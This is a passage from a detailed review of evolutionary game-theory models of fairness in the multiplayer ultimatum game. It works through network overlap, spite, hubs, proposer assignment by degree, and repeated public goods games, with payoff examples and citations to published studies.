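Overlap concentrates a strict agent's rejections on fewer Proposers, without increasing the total number of offers it can block. With six links, the agent votes on 42 offers per round on any network, six in each of its seven groups. On the ring, these offers come from 12 Proposers, who each lose 3.5 of their seven offers on average, whereas on a random network they come from about 36 Proposers, who each lose just over one. A Proposer has reason to change only if its own losses are large enough. On a random network, it takes three strict neighbours to block a Proposer's offers in four of its seven groups.

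### Whether anyone copies the strict agent

This illustration assumes that the Proposer calculates its best response, the offer that would earn it the most. The simulated agents, however, only copy one another, so a strict strategy spreads only if strict agents earn more than the neighbours who might copy them.

Suppose everyone plays the stingy strategy (0.2, 0.2) except one fair agent with (0.6, 0.6), and all Responders must still accept. The fair agent's own offers pass in all seven groups and earn it 2.8. It blocks every other offer in those groups, so it earns nothing as a Responder. A stingy neighbour receives 0.1 from the fair agent's offer in each group they share and earns 1 in each of its other groups. With β = 10, the imitation rule gives these chances that a neighbour who compares itself with the fair agent copies it:

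| Neighbour's position | Groups shared | Neighbour's payoff | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, one place away | 6 | 1.6 | Over 99.9% |
| Ring, two places away | 5 | 2.5 | 95% |
| Ring, three places away | 4 | 3.4 | 0.2% |
| Random network or triangle-free ring | 2 | 5.2 | Almost zero |

On the ring, the fair agent earns less than most of the population but more than its four nearest neighbours. There is about a 65% chance that one of these neighbours copies it before it copies one of them. On a random network, it earns less than all its neighbours and almost certainly gives up its strategy.

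This explanation accounts less easily for the triangle-free ring. There, the fair agent most reduces the earnings of the agents two places away, with whom it shares five groups, but they cannot copy it because they have no link to it. The neighbours who can copy it share only two groups with it and earn nearly twice as much. A lone fair agent therefore does as badly on the ring as on a random network. Yet offers were higher on the ring, from which Santos and colleagues started their rewiring, than on the random network.

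Larger clusters of fair agents do better. If a long row of fair agents borders a long row of stingy ones, the fair agent at the border earns 4.9 and the stingy one 3.1, on both an ordinary ring and a triangle-free ring. Only fair offers pass in each mixed group. A fair agent keeps 1 − p from its own offer, while a stingy agent receives p/6 from it, and both receive the same from everyone else. The fair agent therefore earns more as long as p is below 6/7, the fair split for a group of seven. In pairwise play, the corresponding limit for a growing cluster was one half, the fair split for two.

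These figures assume exact copying. As in pairwise play, errors can make fair agents reject one another's offers unless these stay somewhat above thresholds.

### When half of the votes are enough

The rewiring experiment is the best evidence for structural power. In it, an offer passed if at least three of the six Responders accepted it, so blocking it took four rejections. A strict Responder grouped with five who accept everything could not block any offer.

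How often one Responder's vote decides the outcome depends on how likely the others are to reject. If each of the other five Responders has a 10% chance of rejecting a low offer, one more strict Responder decides the outcome 59% of the time when everyone must accept, but only 0.8% of the time when three acceptances are enough. At 20%, the figures are 33% and 5%. A single vote decides the outcome more often under the three-acceptance rule only when the chance of rejection is above about 32%.

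Overlap can still help, because the same four strict Responders can belong to several of a Proposer's groups. In the earlier example, raising an offer from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the Proposer's payoff if Responders would block the lower offer in at least four of the seven groups. When an offer needs three acceptances, five well-placed strict agents can do this on a ring, but a random network requires 13 because its groups have so few members in common.

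Fair clusters can also grow under this rule, but only against opponents that are not much stingier. In the three mixed groups with the most fair members, stingy offers fail and the fair agent at the border gains on its stingy neighbour. In the other three, every offer passes and the stingy agent gains on the fair one. If stingy agents offer x and fair agents offer p, the border moves in favour of the fair agents only if p is less than halfway between x and 6/7. Against an offer of 0.2, a cluster that offers 0.5 can advance, but one that offers 0.6 retreats. Fairness could still rise in small steps, because once a slightly higher offer has spread, the next one competes against it instead of the original low offer.

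With half the votes required, overlap has to work through clusters of strict agents rather than a single punisher. This weakens the verbal explanation more than the general idea that rejections matter. Stricter rules raised offers much more on the ring than elsewhere, as expected if overlap works through vetoes. Santos and colleagues also conjecture that structural power matters in other group games with thresholds, where nothing happens unless enough members act.

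### Assortment

On most of these networks, agents copy the neighbours they share many groups with. A successful strategy therefore ends up surrounded by copies of itself, and this assortment could favour fairness even if no single agent blocked most of a Proposer's offers.

However, assortment cannot do this without rejections. When an offer of 0.6 is accepted in a group of seven, the payoffs are the same as if the Proposer had put 0.7 into a pot and each member, including the Proposer, had received 0.1 from it. In a public goods game, contributions grow before the members share them, so a cluster of contributors is richer than a cluster of free riders. An accepted offer adds nothing to the total, so a cluster of fair agents is no richer than a cluster of stingy ones.

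When all offers pass, stingy agents at the border of a cluster earn more than fair ones, so fair clusters expand only because mixed groups reject some offers and stingy Proposers lose the share they would have kept. Under the weaker voting rule, fair agents can block offers only if they are clustered. Assortment is therefore partly an alternative to the blocking explanation and partly a condition for it.

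Having few partners may also affect offers when groups don't overlap. *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game* (Iranzo, Floría and colleagues, 2012) found that, in a two-player model, evolution can favour agents who offer what they would themselves accept, but only if agents play with just a fraction of the population and their roles change at random.

### Spite

When an offer of 0.2 is rejected in a two-player game, the Proposer loses four times as much as the Responder. In a group of seven, six Responders share the offer, so each loses only 0.033 and the Proposer loses 24 times as much. If success depends on earning more than one's neighbours, rejection could spread because it makes the neighbours poorer.

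Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it lowers the fitness of both the actor and the victim. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that many supposed examples are really selfish. When competition is local, harming others can directly benefit the actor, because its victims are also its competitors. The review *Punishment* describes punishment that evolves for this reason, even if the target did nothing wrong and does not behave better afterwards. The lone fair agent on the ring fits this description. It earns 2.8, far below the 7 that stingy agents earn elsewhere, but its nearest neighbours are worse off and copy it.

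Replacing that agent with a spiteful one, which offers 0.2 but demands 0.6, shows whether harm alone is enough. When everyone must accept an offer, the spiteful agent earns 5.6, more than any of its six neighbours on the ring. It also earns more than its neighbours on a random network, who earn about 5.1. But the strategy loses its advantage on the ring as soon as it spreads. Two spiteful agents next to each other reject each other's offers in six groups and earn only 0.8 each, less than any of their neighbours. Two fair agents in the same places accept each other's offers and earn 3.4 each, still more than the agents one or two places away.

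Spite can therefore give a strict threshold its first advantage, but the threshold needs fair offers to keep spreading. Spite generally does best when harmful agents mostly meet agents unlike themselves. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on this negative assortment and shows that costly harm can also emerge when links change along with behaviour. On the fixed networks of Santos and colleagues, local copying instead makes neighbours more alike.

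Spiteful agents can also help fair ones without becoming common. Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, began with two strategies in a two-player game. The selfish one makes a tiny offer and accepts anything, while the fair one offers half and rejects tiny offers. Each earns 1 against its own kind and 0.5 against the other, so neither has an advantage under weak selection. When Zhang and Fu added an altruistic strategy that offers half and accepts anything, the selfish strategy gained an advantage because it could exploit the altruists. They then added a spiteful strategy that makes tiny offers and rejects them. This exactly offset the selfish strategy's advantage, because spiteful agents rejected selfish agents' offers but accepted fair ones.

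The strategies that survive may indicate whether spite is responsible for higher offers. In a model by Patrick Forber and Rory Smead, described in Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds*, the survivors made fair offers but also accepted low ones. Spiteful players therefore had no reason to punish the survivors, who could take whatever spiteful players offered. The results of Santos and colleagues in a well-mixed population look somewhat similar, since stricter rules raised offers but not acceptance thresholds. On the ring, both rose, which fits an explanation based on clusters of strict agents better than one based on spite.

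Average offers and thresholds cannot settle the matter because they don't show which offers go with which thresholds. A population in which half the agents play (0.6, 0.6) and half play (0.2, 0.2) has the same averages as one in which half play (0.6, 0.2) and half play (0.2, 0.6). People's rejections are also ambiguous. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, found that some people who reject low offers share fairly when nobody can veto their decision, while others are spiteful.

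### Drift

The drift towards one half from errors and exploration cannot easily explain why a ring is fairer than a random network, because Santos and colleagues used the same error size, exploration rate and selection strength on both. Drift could, however, help the first strict clusters to form. When three acceptances are enough, a strict Responder whom the others outvote still receives its share of the low offer, so its high threshold does not lower its payoff. The same is true when a group has two or three strict Responders, but four begin to block offers. On a ring, agents copy from nearby, so chance can make high thresholds common in one place while they remain rare elsewhere. A random network has few such places, because an agent's neighbours connect to almost entirely different parts of the population.

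### Separating play from copying

Peña and Rochat distinguish an interaction network, which determines who plays with whom, from a replacement network, which determines who copies whom. The two variants suggested in the previous section each change only one of these networks, so they could help tell these explanations apart.

If agents kept the ring's groups but could copy anyone, similar agents would no longer cluster, and each group would contain a random mix of strategies. Because agents add up their payoffs over groups, each strategy would then earn the same on average on a ring as on a random network. Overlap would change only how unevenly the losses from vetoes are spread among agents. If the ring still produced fairer offers, these uneven losses would be the likely reason, since clustering would be ruled out. If the difference disappeared, overlap must work through local copying.

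If the ring determined only who could copy whom, and groups formed at random, similar agents would still cluster on the ring. But they would rarely play together, and their vetoes would mostly hurt agents who could not copy them. Local drift would then be a more plausible cause of high offers than blocking, assortment in play or spite.

To test for spite, one could leave both networks unchanged and forbid agents to demand more than they offer. Fair agents could still be as strict as before, so a fall in offers would suggest that spiteful agents had been helping fair ones. To test for blocking, one could replace copying with a rule that agents adjust their offers according to their own earnings. Such agents can respond to vetoes without seeing anyone else's strategy.

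No published study appears to have run these tests on the multiplayer ultimatum game. The nearest one for fairness is Suzuki and colleagues' two-player model, which placed one Proposer and one Responder on each site of a 25-by-25 grid. With local play, the two at each site played together. With global play, all Proposers first moved to random sites. In both versions, new Proposers and Responders inherited their strategies from the same site or one of its four neighbours. Separating whom players meet from whom they copy suits games with fixed roles, as *Bribery games on inter-dependent regular networks* also argues, because players in a bribery game meet people in the other role but copy people in their own.

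The advantage of local play under strong selection came from short-lived bursts of fairness. Offers and thresholds stayed near 0.05 most of the time but occasionally rose together, sometimes to about 0.5, before falling back. These bursts began when a generous Proposer and a demanding Responder appeared at the same site. The Responder earned more than its neighbours, so its strategy spread to nearby sites, where Responders using it rejected stingy Proposers' offers. Once the fair strategies had taken over, a lower threshold no longer reduced a player's payoff, and offers and thresholds began to fall.

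This experiment only partly separates the effects of play from those of copying. Moving the Proposers every generation also broke up any clusters of similar Proposers, which could explain the lower offers under global play. The model also has no overlapping groups, because each Responder decided alone. Suzuki and colleagues avoided fully global copying because, under strong selection, a single lucky individual could then take over the whole population at once. This should be less of a problem with Santos and colleagues' imitation rule, because only one agent copies at a time.

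Studies of cooperation have varied the two networks more freely. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* describes simulations in which agents could play with, or copy, others up to a chosen number of links away. When agents played public goods games only with direct neighbours, cooperation first fell as they copied from further away. Under two of the three updating rules, it then recovered or stopped falling. Changing how far away agents copy from can therefore affect cooperation even when the groups stay the same, though not always in the same direction.

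### Overlapping groups in hypergraphs

Most recent research on overlapping groups uses hypergraphs and studies cooperation rather than fairness. Researchers usually model cooperation as contributing to a common pot, and calculate how much the pot must multiply contributions before evolution favours contributing.

Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, derived a formula for this threshold under weak selection. In one example, 100 agents each belong to four groups of four. If the groups consist of neighbours on a ring, such as agents 1 to 4, 2 to 5 and so on, the threshold is about 2.6. If no two agents share more than one group, it is 3.35. Guo and colleagues also swapped members between groups at random, keeping the number and size of groups constant, and found that the threshold rose as agents' meetings were spread over more partners.

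In this model, agents are more likely to copy those with whom they share more groups, so overlap in play again comes with overlap in copying. For seven groups of seven in a large population, the formula gives a required multiplication factor of about 4.3 if the groups come from a ring and 6.1 if no two agents meet twice. Both are far above 1, the factor that corresponds to an accepted offer in the ultimatum game. The benefit of overlap for contributors therefore does not extend to generous Proposers unless rejections give them an advantage.

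Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, come closer to separating play from copying. Each of their 1,500 agents played four two-player games and two three-player games, with a separate strategy for each type. The researchers varied how often the same agents met in both types of game and how often an agent used a neighbour's strategy from one type as a model for the other.

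In one set of simulations, meeting the same partners in different games raised cooperation only when agents often copied across game types. This overlap had no effect when they did so 30% of the time. At 60%, cooperation rose once more than about 70% of the pairs also met in a three-player game. At 90%, overlap helped at almost every level, and nearly complete overlap led to full cooperation. More overlap also meant fewer different partners, from a maximum of eight down to four, so the experiment does not separate the effect of repeated meetings from the effect of having fewer partners.

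How agents choose whom to copy can matter as much as how they are grouped. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, kept the hypergraph fixed and varied how many groups an agent consulted and how many members of each. Cooperation did best when agents consulted one member from each of several groups, and worst when they got all their information from one group. In a snowdrift game, where contributors share the cost of a common benefit, some hypergraphs supported cooperation less well than an unstructured population when agents consulted a single group, but better when they consulted several.

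The rule used by Santos and colleagues, in which an agent compares itself with one random neighbour, is among the least favourable to cooperation. Wang and colleagues examined a close equivalent, in which an agent picks a random group and then compares itself with a random member. Their threshold for this rule does not depend on overlap. With 1,000 agents, each in seven groups of seven, the pot must multiply contributions by about seven to reach the threshold, at which point contributors get their money back and the dilemma disappears. The formula of Lin and colleagues gives the same result for pairwise comparison.

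Overlap did help under another rule that Wang and colleagues studied, in which an agent favours groups with high average earnings when choosing one and then copies a random member of it. For the same numbers of agents and groups, their formula gives a threshold of about 3.8 if no two groups share more than one member and 1.5 if the groups are those of a ring. These results assume weak selection. Santos and colleagues used β = 10 and added up payoffs from 49 games, so the results do not rule out an effect of overlap in the ultimatum game. Still, research on cooperation offers little support for such an effect under the copying rule that Santos and colleagues used.

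Copying from successful groups, the rule that helps contributors most, might even make offers less fair. Groups with many contributors earn more, so agents who follow this rule tend to copy contributors. But in the ultimatum game, a group earns most when all its offers pass, however unequal they are. A strict Responder among stingy Proposers lowers the group's earnings, so agents who copy from the richest groups would tend to avoid the strict strategies that fairness depends on.

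## Networks with hubs, and who gets to propose

Every agent in the rings and homogeneous random networks discussed so far has the same number of links and plays in the same number of groups. A hub has far more links than its neighbours, so it plays in far more groups, and the group centred on it is far larger than theirs.

A hub with 40 neighbours, each linked only to it and to one other hub of the same size, plays in 41 groups. One is its own group of 41 members, and the other 40 are its neighbours' groups of three. Each neighbour plays in only three groups, its own and the two centred on the hubs.

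Suppose each group plays once with a randomly drawn Proposer, everyone makes the same offer and all offers pass. Each member of a group of N then expects to earn 1/N, whatever the offer is. The hub earns 13.4 in total and each neighbour 0.38. Most of this gap comes from the number of games, but the hub also earns 2.6 times as much per game because nearly all its groups are small. With β = 10, a neighbour that compares itself with the hub is practically certain to copy it, while the hub almost never copies a neighbour.

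In the 2017 model of Santos and colleagues, every member proposes once in each group, so under the same assumptions an agent earns 1 from each group, whatever the group's size. The hub would earn 41 and each neighbour 3. Drawing a single Proposer per group gives hubs a further advantage, even before anyone decides who should propose.

The advantage in copying depends on agents comparing total payoffs. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* reports that networks with unequal degrees help cooperation more when agents add up their payoffs, and that averaging payoffs can remove the benefit of scale-free networks. Both models of group fairness use total payoffs.

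### Drawing the Proposer by degree

Employers, investors and rich countries often make the offer, and they tend to be well connected. Teixeira and colleagues therefore let an agent's number of links influence how often it proposes. They drew one Proposer for each group on scale-free networks with an average of 4, 8 or 16 links per agent.

They used two kinds of network, which Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues (2022) describe in detail in *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness*. Both grow one agent at a time. In a Barabási–Albert network, each newcomer links to existing agents with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have, so well-connected agents gain more links. In a Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin network, each newcomer picks existing links at random and connects to the agents at both ends. This also favours well-connected agents,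 because they are at the end of more links, but every newcomer completes a triangle. The two kinds have the same degree distribution, but the clustering coefficient is low in the first and high in the second.

In a large network of either kind with an average of four links per agent, about half the agents have only two links, and about 1.4% have 20 or more.

An agent j with k_j links becomes the Proposer of its group with probability

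exp(αk_j) / Σ exp(αk_i),

where the sum runs over all members of the group. At α = 0, everyone is equally likely to propose. A positive α favours hubs and a negative one favours agents with few links. In the five-agent network from the first section, the group centred on D has three members with three, two and one links.

| Member | Links | α = −2 | α = 0 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2% | 33% | 87% |
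| D | 2 | 12% | 33% | 12% |
| E | 1 | 87% | 33% | 2% |

At α = 2, each additional link makes an agent 7.4 times as likely to propose. In any group where the others have only a few links, a hub with 40 links is therefore almost certain to propose, whereas it almost never does at α = −2.

The formula of Teixeira and colleagues compares a Responder's threshold with its share of the offer, p/(N − 1), whereas the 2017 model compares it with the whole offer. On networks with hubs, this makes the same threshold much stricter in large groups than in small ones. A Responder with a threshold of 0.1 accepts an offer of 0.2 in a group of three, since its share is 0.1. In a group of 41, it rejects every offer, because even the maximum offer of 1 gives each Responder only 0.025.

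It is not entirely clear which acceptance condition the simulations used. In a short conference version, *Eliciting Fairness in Multiplayer Bargaining through Network-based Role Assignment* (2021), Teixeira, Santos and colleagues describe the condition in words as p ≥ q but give the formula with p/(N − 1). On a poster with the same title, they divide the offer by N.

### Offers fall when hubs propose

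The average offer fell as α rose, so populations evolved higher offers when poorly linked agents usually proposed than when hubs did. The published version, *Eliciting Fairness in N-Player Network Games through Degree-Based Role Assignment* (2021), makes this comparison across different average degrees, group sizes and voting rules, and reports that low-degree Proposers also raised the average payoff.

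A higher average payoff is a separate benefit. Only rejections lower total earnings, so if agents earn more on average across all their games, fewer offers must have been rejected. Low-degree Proposers therefore seem to have made offers that were both higher and more likely to be accepted.

Teixeira and colleagues found exceptions on networks with more links when an offer needed only a few Responders to accept it. This is probably because agents with few links on such networks still belong to fairly large groups. In both kinds of network, nearly every agent has at least half the average number of links, which sets a minimum group size.

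| Average links | Smallest group | Acceptances needed there at M = 0.1 | At M = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 16 | 9 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

With 16 links on average and M = 0.1, even the least connected Proposer needs only one of the eight Responders in its own group to accept, so it can make a low offer with little risk, much as a hub can. Absolute differences in degree are also larger on these networks, so the same α selects the least or most connected member more strictly.

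The average offer covers every agent's strategy, regardless of how often that agent proposes. At α = 2, many agents near hubs hardly ever make an offer, so their p has little effect on anyone's earnings and mostly reflects whom they have copied. The offers that groups vote on could therefore be higher or lower than this average.

Because groups differ in size, there is also no single offer that is fair in all of them. An offer of 2/3 is fair in a group of three, but in a group of 41 it gives each Responder only about 0.017.

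### Two hubs with different strategies

Teixeira and colleagues use an example with two hubs to explain why the Proposer's degree matters. The hubs are linked to each other, and each is also linked to nine leaves, which have no other neighbours. One hub and its leaves offer 0.6, while the other hub and its leaves offer 0.2. All thresholds are zero, so every offer is accepted.

Each hub plays in 11 groups. Nine have two players and are each centred on one of the hub's leaves. The other two have 11 players and are each centred on a hub. The hubs' expected payoffs depend on who proposes.

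| Who proposes | Generous hub earns | Stingy hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves (α = −2) | 5.48 | 1.88 |
| Anyone, with equal probability (α = 0) | 4.64 | 4.72 |
| Hubs (α = 2) | 4.02 | 8.06 |

When leaves propose, the generous hub receives 0.6 from each of its nine leaves in their groups of two, for a total of 5.4. The stingy hub receives 1.8 from its leaves in such groups. The small remainder of each hub's payoff comes from the two larger groups. If the stingy hub compares itself with the generous one, it will almost certainly copy the generous hub's strategy, and its leaves will then copy that strategy too.

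When hubs propose, each keeps what it doesn't offer, so the stingy hub earns twice as much as the generous one and its strategy spreads instead. With equal probabilities, their payoffs differ by only 0.08, and the generous hub has a 69% chance of copying the stingy one when it compares the two payoffs.

The generous hub does well because its leaves give up part of their payoff. When leaves propose, each generous leaf earns 0.50, while each stingy leaf earns 0.91. A leaf of the generous hub could raise its payoff to 0.94 by offering 0.2, but the other leaves cannot copy it because they have no link to it. Its only neighbour is the hub, which still earns 5.08, so the leaf will almost certainly go back to copying the hub.

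With hubs, low-degree agents can give more than they receive, and others copy the agent that benefits. High offers can therefore spread even if nobody rejects low ones. On networks where all agents have the same degree, the growth of fair clusters does depend on rejections.

Rejections may strengthen the effect, since a hub has far more structural power over a leaf than the leaf has over the hub. If everyone must accept, a leaf should raise its offer to meet almost any demand the hub makes. But under the condition in the previous section, a hub offering 0.2 in a star with nine leaves should raise its offer only if a leaf demands no more than 0.36, assuming that Responders compare their thresholds with the whole offer. Low-degree Proposers are therefore easier to push into raising their offers, at least when one vote can block an offer.

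Both mechanisms, however, can push offers past an equal split. The generous leaves already offer more than half in their groups of two, and their hub would earn still more if they offered 0.9. A strict hub could also push their offers higher. In these groups, a rising average offer therefore indicates greater fairness only up to one half.

### How unequal the payoffs become

Teixeira and colleagues also found that when hubs usually proposed, they earned about five times as much per game as agents with few links at M = 0.1, and about three times as much at M = 0.9. Letting agents with few links propose reduced this inequality more than the stricter voting rule at M = 0.9 did.

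In a group of three, a Proposer that offers 0.29 keeps about five times as much as each Responder receives, and one that offers 0.40 keeps three times as much. These ratios only give a sense of scale, because agents play in groups of different sizes.

Part of the gap would exist even if everyone proposed equally often. In the example with 40 neighbours, the hub earned 2.6 times as much per game only because it played mostly in groups of three, while its neighbours played mostly in groups of 41. That example is extreme, but it shows that hubs making the offers cannot explain all of a fivefold gap. The gap should be compared with the ratio on the same network at α = 0.

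A stricter rule can help poorly linked agents by giving them a veto in their own groups. Suppose an agent's only two neighbours are hubs, and one of them proposes. At M = 0.1, one acceptance is enough, so the other hub can approve a low offer alone. At M = 0.9, both Responders must accept. The stricter rule makes no difference in a group of two, which has only one Responder. In the group of 41, it raises the required acceptances from 4 to 36.

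The published ratios also compare earnings in a typical game, so they leave out the number of games each agent plays. A hub with 40 links plays 41 games, while an agent with two links plays three. If the hub earns five times as much per game, it earns about 68 times as much in total, and imitation depends on the total.

Higher offers do not always reduce inequality in total payoffs. In the example with two hubs, when leaves propose, the stingy hub earns about twice as much as each of its leaves, while the generous hub earns 11 times as much as each of its leaves. The right to propose helps poorly connected agents only if they can keep a reasonable share of the resource, and imitating a successful hub can lead them to give most of it away. This is a reason to judge role assignment by payoffs as well as offers, for example when an organisation lets its less connected members make proposals.

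A society might also decide who proposes by something other than degree. In Krakovská and Hanel's model, a social hierarchy influences the roles, and an agent's place in it depends partly on how the agent fares in the game. They identify three main factors that determined whether agents became greedy or generous: this hierarchy, how links form, and the age at which agents start to reproduce.

### Role assignment in two-player games

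*Adaptive role switching promotes fairness in networked ultimatum game* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2013) compared several ways of assigning roles in pairs, before Teixeira and colleagues extended the question to groups. According to Teixeira and colleagues, letting the better-connected partner propose led to unfair offers, which agrees with their own finding in groups.

The evidence from the dictator game is less uniform. In that game, one player divides the resource and the other has to accept the division, so there are no thresholds or rejections. In *Impact of roles assignation on heterogeneous populations in evolutionary dictator game*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2014) assigned the roles by degree and, according to Teixeira and colleagues, concluded that the effect depends on how agents update their strategies.

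The two-hub example shows how this can happen, because it assumes that every offer is accepted, which effectively makes it a dictator game. When agents compare total earnings, a generous hub almost never copies a stingy leaf, because the hub earns 5.08 and the leaf only 0.94. When they compare average earnings per game, the hub earns 0.46 and the leaf 0.47. The hub then copies the leaf about half the time when it compares the two, and its other leaves may follow. The hub's generosity no longer protects its strategy, though the hub still influences more agents than a leaf does.

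This change does not always reverse the result. In *Degree-based assignation of roles in ultimatum games on scale-free networks*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2013) simulated two types of agents in the two-player game, one of which wants the same amount in either role. For one of the types, low-degree Proposers raised offers whether agents added up their payoffs or normalised them, but results for the other type differed. Sinatra and colleagues, who did not assign roles by degree, also found that hubs and poorly linked agents behaved in opposite ways. Which group was more generous depended on how agents' offers and thresholds were related.

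Teixeira and colleagues let offers and thresholds vary independently, so they didn't build a relation between the two into the agents. But they used only one imitation rule, with payoffs added up over groups. Given the results from two-player games, it is risky to assume that low-degree Proposers would also raise offers in groups under other rules. The obvious first check would be to repeat the group simulations with payoffs averaged per game.

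### Does more overlap help when there are hubs?

The two kinds of scale-free network could offer a test of structural power, because they have the same degree distribution but differ in clustering. An agent with two links belongs to three groups. On the highly clustered network, its two neighbours are linked to each other, so both belong to all three groups and each has a structural power of 1 over the agent. On a Barabási–Albert network, the two neighbours are usually not linked, in which case each belongs to only two of the groups and has a structural power of 2/3.

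If structural power determines fairness, offers should be higher on the clustered network. Average structural power may differ only modestly between the two networks, however, because a hub with 40 links brings together 780 pairs of neighbours, most of which meet only in the hub's group on either network. These pairs make up much of the average, but their members have little influence on each other's deals.

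It remains unknown whether structural power predicts offers on scale-free networks. Teixeira and colleagues did not measure structural power and give no figures for how much offers differed between the two kinds of network. Santos and colleagues did not simulate the multiplayer game on either kind.

Cimpeanu and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a two-player game with random roles. On both kinds of network, 2,000 agents with four links on average played the game. Offers and thresholds could each be either 0.6 or 0.1, and agents added up their payoffs and imitated each other with a strength equivalent to β = 10. Without outside intervention, fair offers were more common on the highly clustered networks. This is consistent with the expected effect of structural power, but clustering was also higher, and the agents played only in pairs.

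Their main question was how an outside investor can promote fairness most cheaply by paying agents that behave fairly. On Barabási–Albert networks, the cheapest way to make at least 75% of offers fair was to pay only the most influential agents. When the investor considered only the ten agents with the most links, the total cost was about 67,000 units of payoff, compared with about 113,000 for paying agents with too few fair neighbours. To make 99% of offers fair, paying agents with too few fair neighbours still cost about 113,000, but paying the most connected agents cost about 513,000. Cimpeanu and colleagues explain that the hubs' influence does not extend far enough towards the poorly linked agents at the edges of the network.

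Clustering made a few influential agents even more effective at first. On the highly clustered networks, considering only two agents was enough to reach 75%, at a cost of about 15,000. These agents were selected for their links to other influential agents, not simply for having many links. Reaching 99% again cost far more through the most connected agents (about 1.26 million) than through the method based on neighbours (123,000).

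The two-hub example does not show this limit because every leaf is linked to a hub. On a larger network, a generous hub might spread generous offers to its neighbours while low offers persist several links away. The agents in these models also cannot recognise that they occupy a hub and change their behaviour, as people might in studies such as *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*.

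## Repetition over time: remembering past rounds and leaving partners

In the network models discussed so far, an agent meets the same partners in several groups but never reacts to what they do. People who deal with one another over time can remember what a partner did and respond to it, or they can leave and find someone else. Either response can leave a player who makes low offers worse off, even if groups do not overlap.

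### Contributing only when enough others did

Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues (2012) studied groups that meet repeatedly, so that each decision can depend on earlier ones. They used a repeated N-person prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which each member decides every round whether to contribute to a common pot. According to *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014), defectors in this model never contribute, while reciprocators contribute only if at least T members did so in the previous round.

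Consider a group of five in which each contribution costs 1 and the pot is tripled and split equally. If k members contribute, everyone receives 0.6k. A contribution returns only 0.6 to the person who makes it, so defecting always earns more in a single round. If another round follows with a probability of 96%, the value Pinheiro and colleagues use in their model, the group plays 25 rounds on average. Suppose that reciprocators contribute in the first round.

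If T is 4 and the group has exactly four reciprocators, they keep contributing, and each expects to earn 25 × 1.4 = 35. If one of them defected instead, the other three would contribute once and then stop, leaving the defector with 1.8. The four reciprocators will contribute whatever the fifth member does, so that member expects 60 as a defector but only 50 as a reciprocator.

Reciprocating therefore pays when one more contributor keeps the others going, and loses money when there are too few reciprocators or more than enough. For a large population that forms random groups of five, the same payoffs give these results:

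| Contributors demanded (T) | Share of reciprocators needed before they spread | Share at which they stop spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 3 | 6% | 65% |
| 4 | 15% | 93% |
| 5 | 30% | 100% |

Van Segbroeck and colleagues likewise found that reciprocators need a minimum share of the population to get started and can then coexist with defectors. Their populations also cycled between cooperation and defection. According to Pinheiro and colleagues, each group size has one value of T that best promotes cooperation. The table suggests why that value might be neither the lowest nor the highest. Reciprocators who demand little tolerate many defectors, while those who demand a lot need more of their own kind before they can spread.

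Strict reciprocators also cope badly with mistakes. If each of five members does the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time, only 77% of rounds pass without an error. Cooperation would last about four rounds before an error ended it if T = 5, but would survive a single error if T = 4.

Van Segbroeck and colleagues define fairness as a player's own standard for an acceptable group outcome, expressed here by T. This standard resembles an acceptance threshold more than an offer, and it does not require an equal division. For example, with T = 4, a lone defector earns 2.4 per round and the four reciprocators earn 1.4 each, yet the reciprocators keep cooperating. Van Segbroeck and colleagues found that the level of fairness that evolves depends on the dilemma.

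Even this kind of fairness depends on which strategies a model allows. Pinheiro and colleagues included every strategy that responds to the number of contributors in the previous round, or 128 strategies for groups of five. The most successful was All-or-None, which contributes only after a round in which either everyone or no one contributed. When one member makes a mistake, the whole group defects once and then returns to full cooperation. No single value of T describes this behaviour, because an All-or-None player contributes after a round with no contributors but not after a round with four. Evolution may therefore favour quick recovery from errors over any particular standard of fairness.

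All-or-None also resists a kind of drift that harms reciprocators. Pinheiro and colleagues note that unconditional contributors can spread by chance among reciprocators, much as soft agents spread among fair ones in the ultimatum game. All-or-None players avoid this drift because they exploit unconditional contributors after an error.

A longer memory does not necessarily help. *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and Wang, 2024) studies All-or-None players, who wait for K unanimous rounds before contributing. By the paper's formula, with an error rate of 1%, five such players contribute 94% of the time if K is 1 but only 60% if K is 10. For ten players, the figures are 90% and 37%. A longer wait punishes defectors more severely, but also punishes mistakes, and an intermediate K did best in competition with other strategies. Zhang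 and colleagues restored much of the lost cooperation with a strategy in which players overlook one deviation after a long enough run of unanimous rounds.

### A repeated ultimatum game

Reciprocity is easier to study when each player has only one partner. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) models a Proposer and a Responder who meet for several rounds. In each round, the Proposer offers either 0.5 or 0.05, and the Responder simultaneously demands one of the same two amounts. A deal fails only when the Proposer offers 0.05 and the Responder demands 0.5.

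Each player has one of four strategies. Fair players always choose 0.5, and unfair players always choose 0.05. Compliers copy what the other player chose in the previous round, so a complying Proposer offers what the Responder last demanded. Anti-compliers do the opposite of what the other player last chose. Compliers and anti-compliers both start with 0.5.

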